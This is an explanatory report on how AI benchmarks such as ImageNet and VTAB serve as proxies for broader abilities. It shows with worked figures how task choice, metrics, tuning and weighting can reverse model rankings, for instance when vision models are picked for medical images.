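# Benchmarks as Proxies: How Test Tasks Can Diverge from the Goals They Are Meant to Measure

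## What a benchmark score is meant to tell us

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare models. For a vision model, it may be several thousand photographs with correct labels; for a language model, it may be a set of exam questions with an answer key. People usually want to know something broader, such as how well a model recognizes objects or writes programs. That ability or outcome is the target. Because the target is hard to measure directly, they use the benchmark as a proxy. A good score is evidence of success on the target only if the tasks represent it.

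Suppose a hospital laboratory wants a model to sort microscope slides of lymph nodes into those with tumour and those without. It has no labelled slides to test candidates on, so it can only compare their scores on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that ResNet-50, a network from 2015, gets 82.6% right on a relabelled version of the ImageNet test. Meta's own paper on its much newer family of general vision models, *DINOv3* (2025), reports 87.0% for the small version and 89.3% for the base version. The laboratory chooses the DINOv3 base version because it has the highest score.

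Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested these networks on slides of this kind. They trained a small classifier on top of each network with 270 slides and tested it on 129 others. One of their measures was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen tumour slide a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). ResNet-50 reached 0.842, the small DINOv3 0.840 and the base version 0.805, the reverse of their order on ImageNet. UNI, a model built for pathology, reached 0.965.

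The ImageNet score was still a fair guide to performance on some medical images, though a poor one on others. On the slides, the result depends on the measure. Both DINOv3 versions beat ResNet-50 on plain accuracy, the share of slides sorted correctly (0.847 and 0.800 against 0.713). On CT scans, the base version beat CT-CLIP, a model made for such scans, with an AUC of 0.798 against 0.731.

### The parts of a benchmark

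*UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models that read ultrasound, illustrates the vocabulary of benchmarks. An item is one test image with its correct answer. A task is a set of items scored by one rule, called the metric. One task, for instance, is to sort thyroid nodules into two classes on 614 test images. The metric for sorting tasks here is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. For outlining tasks it is the Dice score, which measures how far the model's outline overlaps with the expert's. The 21 tasks together make up a suite, and the public table that ranks models by their scores is a leaderboard. Some suites cover a much wider range of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), whose 19 image tasks include two medical ones.

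Most models go through two stages of training before such a test. In pre-training, developers train a model on broad data, about 1.7 billion images in the case of DINOv3. In fine-tuning, someone adjusts the model with examples from a particular task. Radhachandran and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a less computationally demanding method that freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a new output part. Full fine-tuning usually did much better, and otherwise did as well. Liu and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen on the slides, so a hospital laboratory that can fine-tune the whole network might get different scores.

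The task matters as much as the kind of image. In the ultrasound suite, a DINOv3 model ranked first at outlining diseased tissue, with a score of 0.794. At classifying disease, the best DINOv3 model scored 0.583 and the leading model scored 0.645, each with a standard error of a little over 0.02. Four of the image collections are used for both kinds of task. A buyer who knew only that a model was "good at ultrasound" would not know which of the two tasks to use it for.

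### Why anyone settles for a proxy

Without a benchmark, the hospital could have its pathologists label a few thousand slides from the archive and then run every candidate on them. That would be slow and expensive, and the next hospital would have to do it all again. With a benchmark, someone pays for the labels once, anyone can repeat the test, and everybody's results are on the same scale.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to the need of DARPA, the US defence research agency, to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. Early AI researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years and had not delivered. In the late 1980s, DARPA settled on a routine: choose a concrete problem, publish data for building models, and score everyone on data it had held back.

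The routine worked rather well. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in the yearly ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, which did much to turn the field towards deep learning. Researchers also adopted techniques because they improved ImageNet results, and those techniques are now in general use. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a 2024 Nobel Prize for protein-structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark in their field. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including Goodhart's law (roughly, that competition makes a measure unreliable). But Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that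 benchmarks have in some sense worked.

### From the score to the target

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a framework from psychological and educational testing to set out conditions under which reasoning like the buyer's would hold. A measurement supports a conclusion only when combined with assumptions, and each further step away from the test requires more of them. The conditions they give are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so weaker ones are sometimes enough.

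A benchmark score is the sum of the errors on the test items divided by the number of items. The first inference from it, called generalization, is from these items to new items of the same task. It holds if the model is independent of the test items, if the items are independent draws from the same population, and if there are enough of them. This takes more items than one might think. With 129 slides, an accuracy of 0.847 has a standard error of √(0.847 × 0.153 / 129), or about 0.03, and the gap between the small and the base DINOv3 is about six slides. The clearest failure of independence is contamination, where test items appear in a model's training data. Radhachandran and colleagues warn of this risk in their own results, because the model that scored best on their non-diagnostic sorting tasks had both of the source datasets in its pre-training data.

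The next step is extrapolation from one task to other tasks and datasets. It assumes that performance holds up across related problems and kinds of data, and that a score on one metric is informative about scores on others. The hospital's buyer relied on both assumptions without noticing. The first is often safe within everyday photography. According to *CheXtransfer* (2021), Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks on 12 image datasets and found a rank correlation of up to 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy elsewhere. *CheXtransfer* examined the same question for chest X-rays and found no correlation, according to *HistoTransfer* (2021). Even a change of hospital can matter. The small DINOv3's accuracy fell from 0.847 to 0.761 on slides from medical centres that had supplied none of the training material, while UNI's fell only from 0.951 to 0.937.

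Freiesleben and Zezulka separate this from conceptualization, the step from a set of benchmarks to the ability itself. The problem must capture what is essential to the ability, the data must represent its categories properly, and the metric must reflect what it means to do well. Whether these conditions hold has to be settled by argument, not by more data. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although by one estimate about a fifth of its pictures have several plausible ones. To make up for that, the contest allowed five guesses per picture. A model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer therefore gets full marks despite four unrelated guesses, which makes the metric a questionable measure of seeing well.

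The last step is deciding to use the model for some purpose. The rule for acting on its output must reflect the value of each outcome, treat groups of people fairly and have no harmful wider effects. Accuracy can mislead badly here. The small DINOv3 classified about 85% of the slides correctly and ResNet-50 about 71%, yet DINOv3 missed 32% of the tumour slides and ResNet-50 only 22%. DINOv3 was more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms. A laboratory that considers a missed tumour far worse than an unnecessary second look might reasonably prefer ResNet-50, or lower the threshold at which DINOv3 flags a slide and accept more false alarms.

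In testing theory, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, and predictive validity is the degree to which its scores forecast results outside the test. A test can have one without the other. Sorting dog photographs doesn't measure the ability to read human tissue, but if it happened to rank models in the same order as the slides do, the hospital could still use it. A test made of real tumour slides may measure the right ability and still forecast poorly for a laboratory with a different scanner. Evidence for either kind of validity is often missing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

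### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

Benchmark scores can be too high for every model, or they can rank the models in the wrong order. If every score is ten points too high, a buyer who only has to choose among the models still chooses correctly, but the inflated scores mislead a laboratory head who must decide whether any of the models may clear a slide without a pathologist looking at it. A wrong ranking can lead the buyer to choose the wrong model, even when the scores are right on average.

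ImageNet is the standard example of a benchmark whose accuracy scores don't carry over to new data but whose model rankings do. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), rebuilt the test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models hardly changed. On one of the new test sets, each of the 13 best models moved by one place at most. Salaudeen and Hardt, in *ImageNot* (2024), built a dataset of the same size with deliberately different categories and noisy labels that no human had checked. They trained six well-known network designs on it from scratch. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but all six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

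Salaudeen and Hardt use a thought experiment to explain why accuracy levels are so fragile. If two copies of a benchmark have different shares of their labels replaced with random ones, a model's accuracy will differ between them although both test the same thing. When a fifth of the labels are random, models that would score 90% and 80% with correct labels will score roughly 72% and 64%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from ten points to eight, so even a sound ranking is an unreliable guide to how much more to pay for a better model.

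The hospital can take some comfort from this, but less than it seems. The six designs span a decade of rapid progress, and rankings hold more easily when models differ widely in performance. Salaudeen and Hardt also trained every design from scratch on the new data, so they compared designs, whereas the hospital is buying a finished model already shaped by its pre-training data. Hardt makes a similar point about language models in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: they train on much of the internet, outsiders cannot tell how much of that material resembles the test, and a weaker model may score higher if its training better prepared it for the test.

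To say how far two rankings agree, researchers often use Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones −1, and a value of 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. Liu and colleagues' AUC results for four models on two sets of chest X-rays make a convenient example:

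| Model | Fourteen chest conditions | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, large | 0.7865 | 0.8708 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.7833 | 0.8666 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.7788 | 0.8667 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.7771 | 0.8831 |

Four models make six pairs. The large DINOv3 ranks above the base and small versions in both columns. The order reverses for base against small and for all three pairs that involve BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, which ranks last in one column and first in the other. Tau is therefore (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33.

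The example also shows a weakness of tau, which counts a swap between two nearly equal models as heavily as a swap between the best and the worst. The small and base versions differ by only 0.0001 on pneumonia, and if that difference had gone the other way, tau would have been 0. It therefore helps to know how many of the swaps exceed the noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranks 16 image-and-text models under two related measures. Of the 120 pairs, 31 changed order, which makes tau (89 − 31) / 120, or 0.48, but only 2 of those swaps exceeded sampling error in both rankings.

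For the hospital's three original candidates, tau between their ranking on ImageNet and their ranking on the slides is −1 by AUC and 0.33 by accuracy. Each value is based on only three pairs, so neither is much evidence about vision models in general.

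## How a vision goal became nineteen test tasks

Houlsby and Zhai (2019) report in *The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, a post on Google's research blog, that a developer who wanted a ready-made network for extracting features from images could choose from over 100, and that each branch of the field tested its networks differently. Their team built VTAB to address this. In the paper of the same name, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) first state their target as a formula and then replace it, piece by piece, with something a laboratory can run.

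### The target on paper

The team wanted a system that could learn many visual jobs from a few examples of each. Call the system A. It includes everything needed to turn labelled images into a working classifier, which usually means a pre-trained network and a procedure for adapting it. A task T is a source of labelled images together with a rule for scoring answers, and P_T is the task distribution. The target is then

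SCOREₙ(A) = E [ Eval_T ( A trained on n examples of T ) ], with T drawn from P_T

To compute this, one would draw a task at random, train A on n labelled examples of it, and score the result on fresh images. E is the average score over infinitely many repetitions, each with a newly drawn task.

The formula is only as definite as P_T, which Zhai and colleagues define informally as "Tasks that a human can solve, from visual input alone." The last four words exclude tasks that need outside knowledge, such as grouping objects by how their names are spelled. The definition more or less settles which tasks belong, but an expectation also needs a weight for each one. Spotting a ripe tomato, finding a crack in a weld and judging whether a shelf is level all qualify. Two laboratories could agree on every task in P_T and still get different scores for the same model because one gives most of the weight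 to inspecting welds.

### What took its place

Zhai and colleagues write that every evaluation would ideally use freshly sampled tasks. Real vision tasks are too expensive to collect each time, so they replaced the expectation over all tasks with an average over 19 hand-picked ones.

| Group | Tasks, with the number of possible answers |
|---|---|
| Natural (7) | everyday objects (102), small photographs of objects and animals (100), textures (47), flowers (102), cat and dog breeds (37), scenes (397), house-number digits (10) |
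| Specialized (4) | land use from satellite (10), aerial scenes (45), tumour in lymph-node tissue (2), grade of diabetic eye disease (5) |
| Structured (8) | number of objects in a computer-drawn scene (8), distance to the nearest one (6), position of a flat shape (16), its orientation (16), horizontal viewing angle of a toy (18), camera elevation (9), distance and type of object in a maze (6), distance to the nearest vehicle on a road (4) |

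The natural group contains ordinary photographs, and the specialized group contains images from equipment such as microscopes and satellites. The structured group tests understanding of a scene's layout, as a step towards vision for robots and other machines that have to act. Convenience clearly helped shape this group, since the team took existing images and gave them new labels. The computer-drawn scenes came from a dataset for answering questions about images, and the flat shapes from one for studying how networks separate factors such as size and position. Three image collections supply two structured tasks each, so the 19 tasks draw on 16 collections.

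They also turned every task into classification so that they could use one network design and one search over training settings for the whole suite. Distance to a vehicle therefore became a choice among four bins, and plain accuracy scores an answer that is one bin off the same as one that is three bins off. For the flat shapes, "position" means only the horizontal coordinate, in 16 bins. This format excluded tasks that require an answer for every pixel, such as outlining a tumour. People can do these tasks by eye, so they belong to P_T, and including them can change which model ranks first, as it did in the ultrasound suite. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the omission but argue that their tasks still require a wide range of visual features, including those for counting, localization and 3D geometry.

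For n they chose 1,000 labelled examples per task, to imitate a modest labelling budget. That gives an average of 500 images per answer on the tissue task and about two and a half on the scenes. The models in the main study also had a slight advantage over what this budget would allow, because the team chose training settings using each task's regular validation set, which is larger than the training sample. They call this "somewhat unrealistic", since anyone who had those labels would train on them, but it made the results less noisy.

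The final score is the mean accuracy over the 19 tasks. Each task gets a weight of 1/19, which gives the structured group 42% of the total, the natural group 37% and the specialized group 21%. These weights follow from how many tasks of each kind the team included, not from P_T. The hospital's question about lymph nodes is one task, so a model that improves by ten points on it gains about half a point on VTAB. The road task has 711 test images and each flat-shape task has 73,728, by the count in *FlexLoRA* (2026), but they all have the same weight. In an appendix, Zhai and colleagues state the assumption behind the plain mean, that the tasks represent P_T without bias. They also tried other averages, which produced similar rankings.

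Accuracy can hide a failure. When the team trained simple classifiers on the full eye-disease dataset, five quite different weak models all scored exactly 73.6%, most likely because each gave the most common grade to nearly every image. In the main study, the network pre-trained on ImageNet labels scored 72.6% on this task.

A fixed set of tasks also encourages researchers to tune their models to it. VTAB therefore forbids pre-training on any of the evaluation images, even without their labels, and forbids logic written for a particular task. These rules prevent one cause of misleading scores, prior exposure to the test, but a model can obey both, do well on these 19 tasks and fail on a twentieth that resembles none of them. Houlsby and Zhai overstate the effect of the rules when they claim that they "ensure" that successful solutions will generalize to future tasks.

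### Could people do the tasks?

Zhai and colleagues did test one part of their definition, that humans can solve such tasks by eye. They showed raters 20 labelled examples of each class, without any hint about what separated the classes, and asked them to sort new images. The raters covered six of the 19 tasks. Their scores are averages over the classes:

| Task | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|
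| Counting objects | 12.5% | 99.0% |
| Satellite land use | 10% | 86.5% |
| Tumour in tissue | 50% | 68.0% |
| Textures | 2.1% | 64.0% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 2.7% | 63.1% |
| Distance in a maze | 33.3% | 49.0% |

People scored above chance on all six. Houlsby and Zhai go further, writing that people can solve VTAB's tasks "relatively easily" after a few examples. That describes the counting task far better than the tissue or maze task. The maze raters also had an easier version than the models did. The full task has six classes, combining three distances with two types of object, but 20 examples per class were too few for raters to learn the object types, so they judged only distance. Zhai and colleagues point out that the scores can't be used to compare people with models, because the two had different numbers of training examples.

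The tissue result also raises a problem for the definition of P_T, which is supposed to exclude tasks that depend on outside knowledge. A pathologist would presumably do much better than the raters' 68%, but because of years of training. Whether reading tissue counts as a purely visual task is a matter of judgment, and the same is true of grading eye disease, which the raters did not try.

Even perfect human scores would have shown only that the tasks belong to P_T, not that they are a fair sample of it. People would score near 99% on every task in a suite of 19 counting tasks, so the suite would pass this check, but it would test almost nothing about a model's ability to recognize flowers or read satellite images. Supporting the claim that VTAB is a representative suite would require comparing its mix of tasks with the mix in P_T, which the informal definition doesn't specify.

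### What the first study found

The main study compared 18 methods. One trained a network from random starting weights, and the other 17 pre-trained it on ImageNet in different ways. Some used ImageNet's labels. Others were self-supervised, meaning the network learned by solving puzzles made from the images, such as working out how far a picture had been rotated. The rest were generative and learned by producing or reconstructing images. The team then fine-tuned each whole network on each task, trying only four combinations of training settings per task. The absolute scores are now out of date, because all the networks were ResNet-50 or similar, and ImageNet's 1.3 million images are far fewer than DINOv3 was trained on.

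Pre-training on ImageNet labels gave a mean score of 65.6%, against 42.1% for training from scratch. The best method, at 67.5%, combined the labels with the rotation puzzle. The rotation puzzle without labels reached 59.5%. Most of the generative models did worse than training from scratch, including some that produced excellent images.

The gain from ImageNet labels varied widely between the task groups. The first two columns below are averages of the published task scores within each group. The last column is for networks trained from scratch on each task's full training set, which ranges from about 2,000 to more than 660,000 images.

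| Group | From scratch, 1,000 examples | ImageNet labels, 1,000 examples | From scratch, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 26.9 | 72.6 | 53.6 |
| Specialized | 65.8 | 82.2 | 85.3 |
| Structured | 43.6 | 51.1 | 89.6 |
| All 19 tasks | 42.1 | 65.6 | 75.4 |

Pre-training raised the mean by 23.5 points, and natural tasks account for almost 17 of them. On structured tasks the gain was 7.5 points, most of it from the road scenes, where accuracy rose from 36.9% to 75.3%. Without that task, the structured average rises only from 44.6% to 47.7%. Pre-training made results worse on three of the eight structured tasks. A developer who wanted a network for judging position in simulated scenes would have gained little from ImageNet, despite the large rise in the overall mean.

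The last column shows how much the results depend on n. With 1,000 examples, pre-training helped a lot on photographs. For specialized and structured tasks, Zhai and colleagues conclude that training from scratch on more labels beat every form of pre-training in the study. A benchmark with a budget of 50,000 labels would have led to a different conclusion about the same networks.

The individual task scores also indicate how much the choice of tasks could matter. The effect of ImageNet pre-training ranged from a loss of 6.9 points on the position of flat shapes to a gain of 75.8 on cat and dog breeds. If the 19 tasks had been independent random draws from P_T, this spread would give the average gain a standard error of about five points, which would leave no doubt that pre-training helps on average but some doubt about how much. For tasks picked by hand, even that margin has no clear meaning,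 because the spread within the suite need not reflect the spread across P_T.

The amount of tuning also affected the results. Zhai and colleagues repeated the comparison for four methods with a much larger search, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each task. The mean from scratch rose to 59.2% and the mean with ImageNet labels to 71.2%, which narrowed the gap from 23.5 points to 12. A network trained with a different self-supervised exercise replaced the rotation-puzzle network in first place. The rotation network's accuracy at counting objects rose from 48.2% to 96.2%. The pre-trained network was the same in both runs, so the first figure had greatly understated how well its features support counting.

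### Frozen features and fine-tuned networks

There is a cheaper way to test a pre-trained network, and it can lead to different conclusions. In linear evaluation, the tester freezes the network and trains a single layer on top, which gives each possible answer a weighted sum of the network's outputs and picks the answer with the highest sum. Zhai and colleagues ran the whole suite this way as well. A selection of the 1,000-example results:

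| Pre-training | Fine-tuned | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels plus rotation | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet labels | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| A tenth of the labels | 61.6 | 51.3 |
| BigBiGAN (generative) | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| BigGAN with class labels (generative) | 35.3 | 42.5 |

Under linear evaluation, the network that won under fine-tuning falls behind the one trained only on ImageNet labels, and BigBiGAN overtakes the one trained with a tenth of the labels. The most striking change is at the bottom of the rankings, where the labelled BigGAN trails the jigsaw network by almost 16 points in one test and leads it in the other. These cases stand out, but only 14 of the 136 pairs among all 17 pre-trained networks change order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.79. The rankings agree less on single tasks, particularly the specialized and structured ones.

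Linear evaluation measures whether a network's features already separate the right answers well enough for a weighted sum to tell them apart. Fine-tuning lets the network change its features to suit the task, so it measures how good a starting point they are. For the network trained on ImageNet labels, the two scores were close on cat and dog breeds (89.1% fine-tuned, 87.7% linear), which are similar to what it had learned. They were far apart on the position of flat shapes (81.0% fine-tuned, 42.7% linear). Training a network to name objects does little to make it encode where they are, and a linear layer can't recover what the frozen features don't make available. On the tissue images, linear evaluation scored slightly higher than fine-tuning (81.1% against 79.7%).

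That last result suggests that fine-tuning millions of parameters on 1,000 examples can spoil features that were already good. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in a newer network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On the small photographs of 100 kinds of object, linear evaluation reached 78.1% and full fine-tuning only 62.4%. On house-number digits, linear evaluation reached 41.5% and full fine-tuning 88.9%. They interpret the first pattern as a sign of overfitting, or at least of features good enough to leave alone, and the second as a sign that the network needs changing.

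Zhai and colleagues call linear evaluation a poor proxy for their purpose and say people would use it in practice only if their infrastructure allowed nothing else. That seems right for their target. But A in the formula includes both the network and the adaptation procedure, so a VTAB score measures the two together. If the hospital laboratory can only train a small classifier on a frozen network, it should give more weight to linear results.

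### How researchers use VTAB now

The 2019 study varied the pre-training and kept the adaptation procedure the same. Much of the 2025 and 2026 work that uses VTAB instead takes one pre-trained network and compares ways of adapting it, especially parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts or adds only a small share of the parameters. *PVeRA* (2025) describes the 1,000-example version, VTAB-1k, as a test of such methods when labels are scarce. *LOFT* (2026) and *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) rely mainly on a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) uses VTAB to test an add-on for pre-trained networks of many sizes. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) try out statistical methods on VTAB's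 leaderboard, which they chose partly because VTAB bans the use of its test images in pre-training.

Comparing adaptation methods is a legitimate use of the formula, since A includes the adaptation, but it changes what the benchmark measures. A high score now shows that a method suits a particular network on these 19 tasks with few labels, and gives much less information about which network to choose.

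The newer methods beat the old ones. In *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2025), linear evaluation has the worst mean score and full fine-tuning the second worst. The differences among the newer methods are small. When Mai and colleagues tuned 14 of them with equal care, 13 scored between 74.7% and 77.6%. One of these adjusts only the network's bias terms, the constants it adds at each layer. Earlier papers had reported this method as inferior, which Mai and colleagues attribute to poor tuning and implementation.

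Steitz and Roth (2024), in *Adapters Strike Back*, found more serious problems in the published code for several methods. Three of the releases stopped training at the point where the test-set result was best, which breaks the rule that the test must stay unseen. When Steitz and Roth trained one of these methods for its full schedule, its mean fell by 1.1 points. Another method had been at a disadvantage because its code scaled pixel values differently from the network's pre-training. Correcting this and improving the training set-up raised its mean from 72.0% to 76.4%, a bigger change than the whole spread among Mai and colleagues' 13 methods.

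The protocol also varies from paper to paper. *FlexLoRA* uses 800 examples for training and 200 for choosing settings, then trains the final model on all 1,000, while *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains on 800. Some papers average the 19 tasks, as Zhai and colleagues did, and others average the three group means, which gives the four specialized tasks a third of the weight. *Aggregate, Decompose, and Fine-Tune* (2023) reports both averages for linear evaluation of a ViT-B/16: 53.0% across the tasks and 57.7% across the groups.

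Tuning for each task is also common. *SaMA* (2026) searches over seven learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and two dropout rates, and keeps the best combination for each task. VTAB's rules allow this if the search range is the same for every task, but a method with a wider search than its rivals has an advantage that the final mean doesn't show. *LOFT* sets its learning rates task by task and takes some of its rivals' scores from an earlier paper, so part of any gap between *LOFT* and those rivals may come from the tuning.

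## How the choice of tasks decides which model wins

Suppose two laboratories tune the same two networks with equal care, each on its own suite of 19 tasks, and reach opposite conclusions about which network is better. One laboratory may have picked an unlucky set of tasks, and a larger suite would probably correct the error. Or it may have picked tasks in a way that favours one network, for instance by using whatever images already had labels. A larger suite chosen the same way would then make the same wrong conclusion look more certain.

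### What more tasks can fix

Let d(T) be one model's lead over another on task T, in points of accuracy. Let p(T) be the weight of T in the task distribution. The lead we want to measure is the average of d weighted by p, written E_p[d].

Let q(T) be the probability that the makers of a suite pick T. Nobody draws the tasks of a hand-picked suite out of a hat, so q is really a description of habits and convenience. The ratio w(T) = q(T)/p(T) is 1 for a kind of task that has its fair share of the suite, 4 for one that is four times too common, and 0 for one that never gets in. On average, a suite made this way shows a lead of

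E_q[d] = Σ q(T) d(T) = Σ p(T) w(T) d(T) = E_p[w d]

The probabilities in q add up to 1, so E_p[w] = Σ p(T) w(T) = 1. Subtracting the lead on the target gives

E_q[d] − E_p[d] = E_p[w d] − E_p[w] E_p[d] = Cov_p(w, d)

The right-hand side is the covariance, across the target's tasks, between how over-represented a task is and how well the first model does on it relative to the second. This is task selection bias. It is positive when the over-represented tasks tend to be the first model's better ones. (The derivation assumes that every task in the suite belongs to the target. A task from outside it adds a further error.)

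Chance error behaves differently. If σ is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task, the average lead over k independent draws from q has a standard error of σ/√k. The expected squared error is then

σ²/k + Cov_p(w, d)²

Four times as many tasks halve the standard error. The covariance doesn't contain k, so it stays the same however large the suite becomes.

The bias depends on which two models are compared as well as on the suite. If one model leads by the same amount on every task, d is constant and the covariance is zero, so even a badly skewed mix of tasks does not bias the comparison. The same suite can badly bias a comparison between two models with different strengths.

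### One pair of networks on VTAB

VTAB is a good example because Zhai and colleagues published the score for every task. They pre-trained one ResNet-50 network on ImageNet labels and another on the same labels plus the task of predicting how an image had been rotated. With 1,000 examples per task and the larger search over training settings, the first network averaged 71.2% and the second 71.5%, a difference of 0.28 points before rounding.

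The rotation network's lead has a standard deviation of about 5 points across the 19 tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.14 points if we treat the tasks as random draws. Its average lead is a quarter of that standard error, and it is ahead on only 9 tasks. On counting objects, it scores 96.2% against 78.8%, a lead of 17.4 points. The scores on every other task differ by at most 6.3 points. Without the counting task, the rotation network trails by an average of 0.67 points.

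Now suppose a developer's work consists of 70% natural tasks, 20% specialized and 10% structured. These shares are invented but plausible for a company that mostly handles ordinary photographs. Assume that the tasks within each VTAB group are typical of their kind. The last column below gives each group's contribution to the covariance, p × (w − 1) × lead.

| Group | Rotation network's lead | Share of VTAB, q | Share of target, p | w | Contribution |
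|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −1.14 | 36.8% | 70% | 0.53 | +0.38 |
| Specialized | −0.40 | 21.1% | 20% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Structured | +1.88 | 42.1% | 10% | 4.21 | +0.60 |

The rotation network trails by 0.69 points on the developer's target but leads by 0.28 on VTAB, a difference of 0.98 points (allowing for rounding). About three-fifths of this difference comes from VTAB over-representing structured tasks, and the rest comes from it under-representing natural tasks, where the rotation network is weaker.

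With σ at 5 points, the developer would need roughly 1,200 tasks to bring the standard error down to half of the 0.28-point lead. If those tasks kept VTAB's proportions and the group averages held, the developer would become fairly sure that the rotation network was better, even though it is not better at the work the company does.

If natural and specialized tasks keep their present ratio, the rotation network leads only when structured tasks make up more than about 32% of the target. It leads there only because of one structured task, counting coloured shapes in a computer-drawn scene. On the other seven, it trails by an average of 0.34, so without the counting task it would trail in all three groups, and no reweighting of the groups would put it ahead. Counting is a legitimate visual ability to test, so this isn't a reason to drop the task. But the comparison depends on how much of the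 target resembles that task, which can't be determined from the 19 accuracy scores.

This example illustrates the arithmetic but does not establish which network is better. The −0.69 has a standard error of about 0.9 if the tasks in each group were random draws. The result also depends on tuning. With the smaller search over settings, the rotation network led by 1.97 points and was ahead on average in every group. The same reweighting reduces that lead by 1.05 points, almost the same bias as before, to 0.92.

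If one model leads another in every group of tasks, no mix of the groups can reverse the ranking. The network that came first in the larger run, which was trained with a different self-supervised exercise, leads the labels-only network by 0.24 points on natural tasks, 0.65 on specialized tasks and 2.88 on structured tasks. A developer choosing between these two would not need to know each group's share of the mix, only that the tasks in each group were fair examples of it.

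### How often the winner changes

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked models on different subsets of the tasks in existing benchmark suites. For SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, they compared 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the set. The order of the top three or the top five varied far more, with almost 60 different orders across the 70 sets.

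In a comparison of 32 models on VTAB, the ranking on the structured tasks alone agreed with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau of about 0.7, which means that roughly 15% of model pairs changed order. Some of this agreement is built in, because the structured tasks make up 42% of the full score. Rankings on single tasks had an average tau of about 0.60 with the full ranking, so about one pair in five changed order. Some tasks correlated negatively with the full ranking, including one that involved judging the distance to the nearest object in a computer-drawn scene.

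A different model won each of the three task groups: natural, specialized and structured. Twelve different models won at least one of the 19 individual tasks, and 20 won at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks.

A model can rank first on a benchmark suite without being the best at any single task. The Long Range Arena compares versions of the transformer (the network design behind most language models) on long inputs. A model called BigBird had the highest average score across its five tasks but didn't win any of them. Dropping the path-finding task from the average puts the plain transformer first, and dropping a task about nested lists instead puts a model called Sparse Transformer first.

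Dehghani and colleagues call this sensitivity task selection bias. In this report's terms, much of it could be chance error. Re-ranking models on parts of a suite shows how much d varies from task to task, and so the size of σ. It can't give the covariance, because that depends on p, and the target can't be identified from the scores. Counting winners also exaggerates the practical damage because, like tau, it ignores the size of the margins.

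They also report that when ten model designs were compared on SuperGLUE, three, including two built on convolutions, never reached the top five on any of the selections of tasks listed. Suites of this kind are fairly good at filtering out models that do poorly on most tasks.

### When five tasks are enough

Zhai and colleagues had earlier found that five well-chosen VTAB tasks could nearly reproduce the full ranking of their 18 models, which seems to contradict the lottery. They searched every possible set of five tasks, and with 1,000 examples per task, the five best sets reached a tau of 0.961 to 0.965. One consisted of counting objects, judging distance in a maze, recognizing cat and dog breeds, detecting tumour in tissue and recognizing scenes. The best sets usually spanned several kinds of image, and all five included counting and the cat and dog breeds.

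A search through thousands of combinations of tasks is bound to find some that fit the models at hand. To check for this, the researchers left out one pair of models at a time, chose the best five tasks using the other models, and tested whether those tasks ranked the missing pair in the right order. The tasks correctly ordered 95.6% of the left-out pairs, which would be equivalent to a tau of about 0.91.

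This result differs from the lottery's partly because these are the best sets of five tasks, while the tau of 0.60 is an average over single tasks. Zhai and colleagues explain their own result by the wide differences among their 18 models, whose mean scores ranged from 31.9% to 67.5%. They warn that the small sets may be less reliable for distinguishing between similar models.

Eighteen models make 153 pairs, and in only seven of those pairs are the two models' published means within one point of each other. A set of tasks that ranked all seven pairs in the wrong order and every other pair correctly would still have a tau of 0.91. The SuperGLUE models, by contrast, were largely variations on the transformer, so many of them had similar scores.

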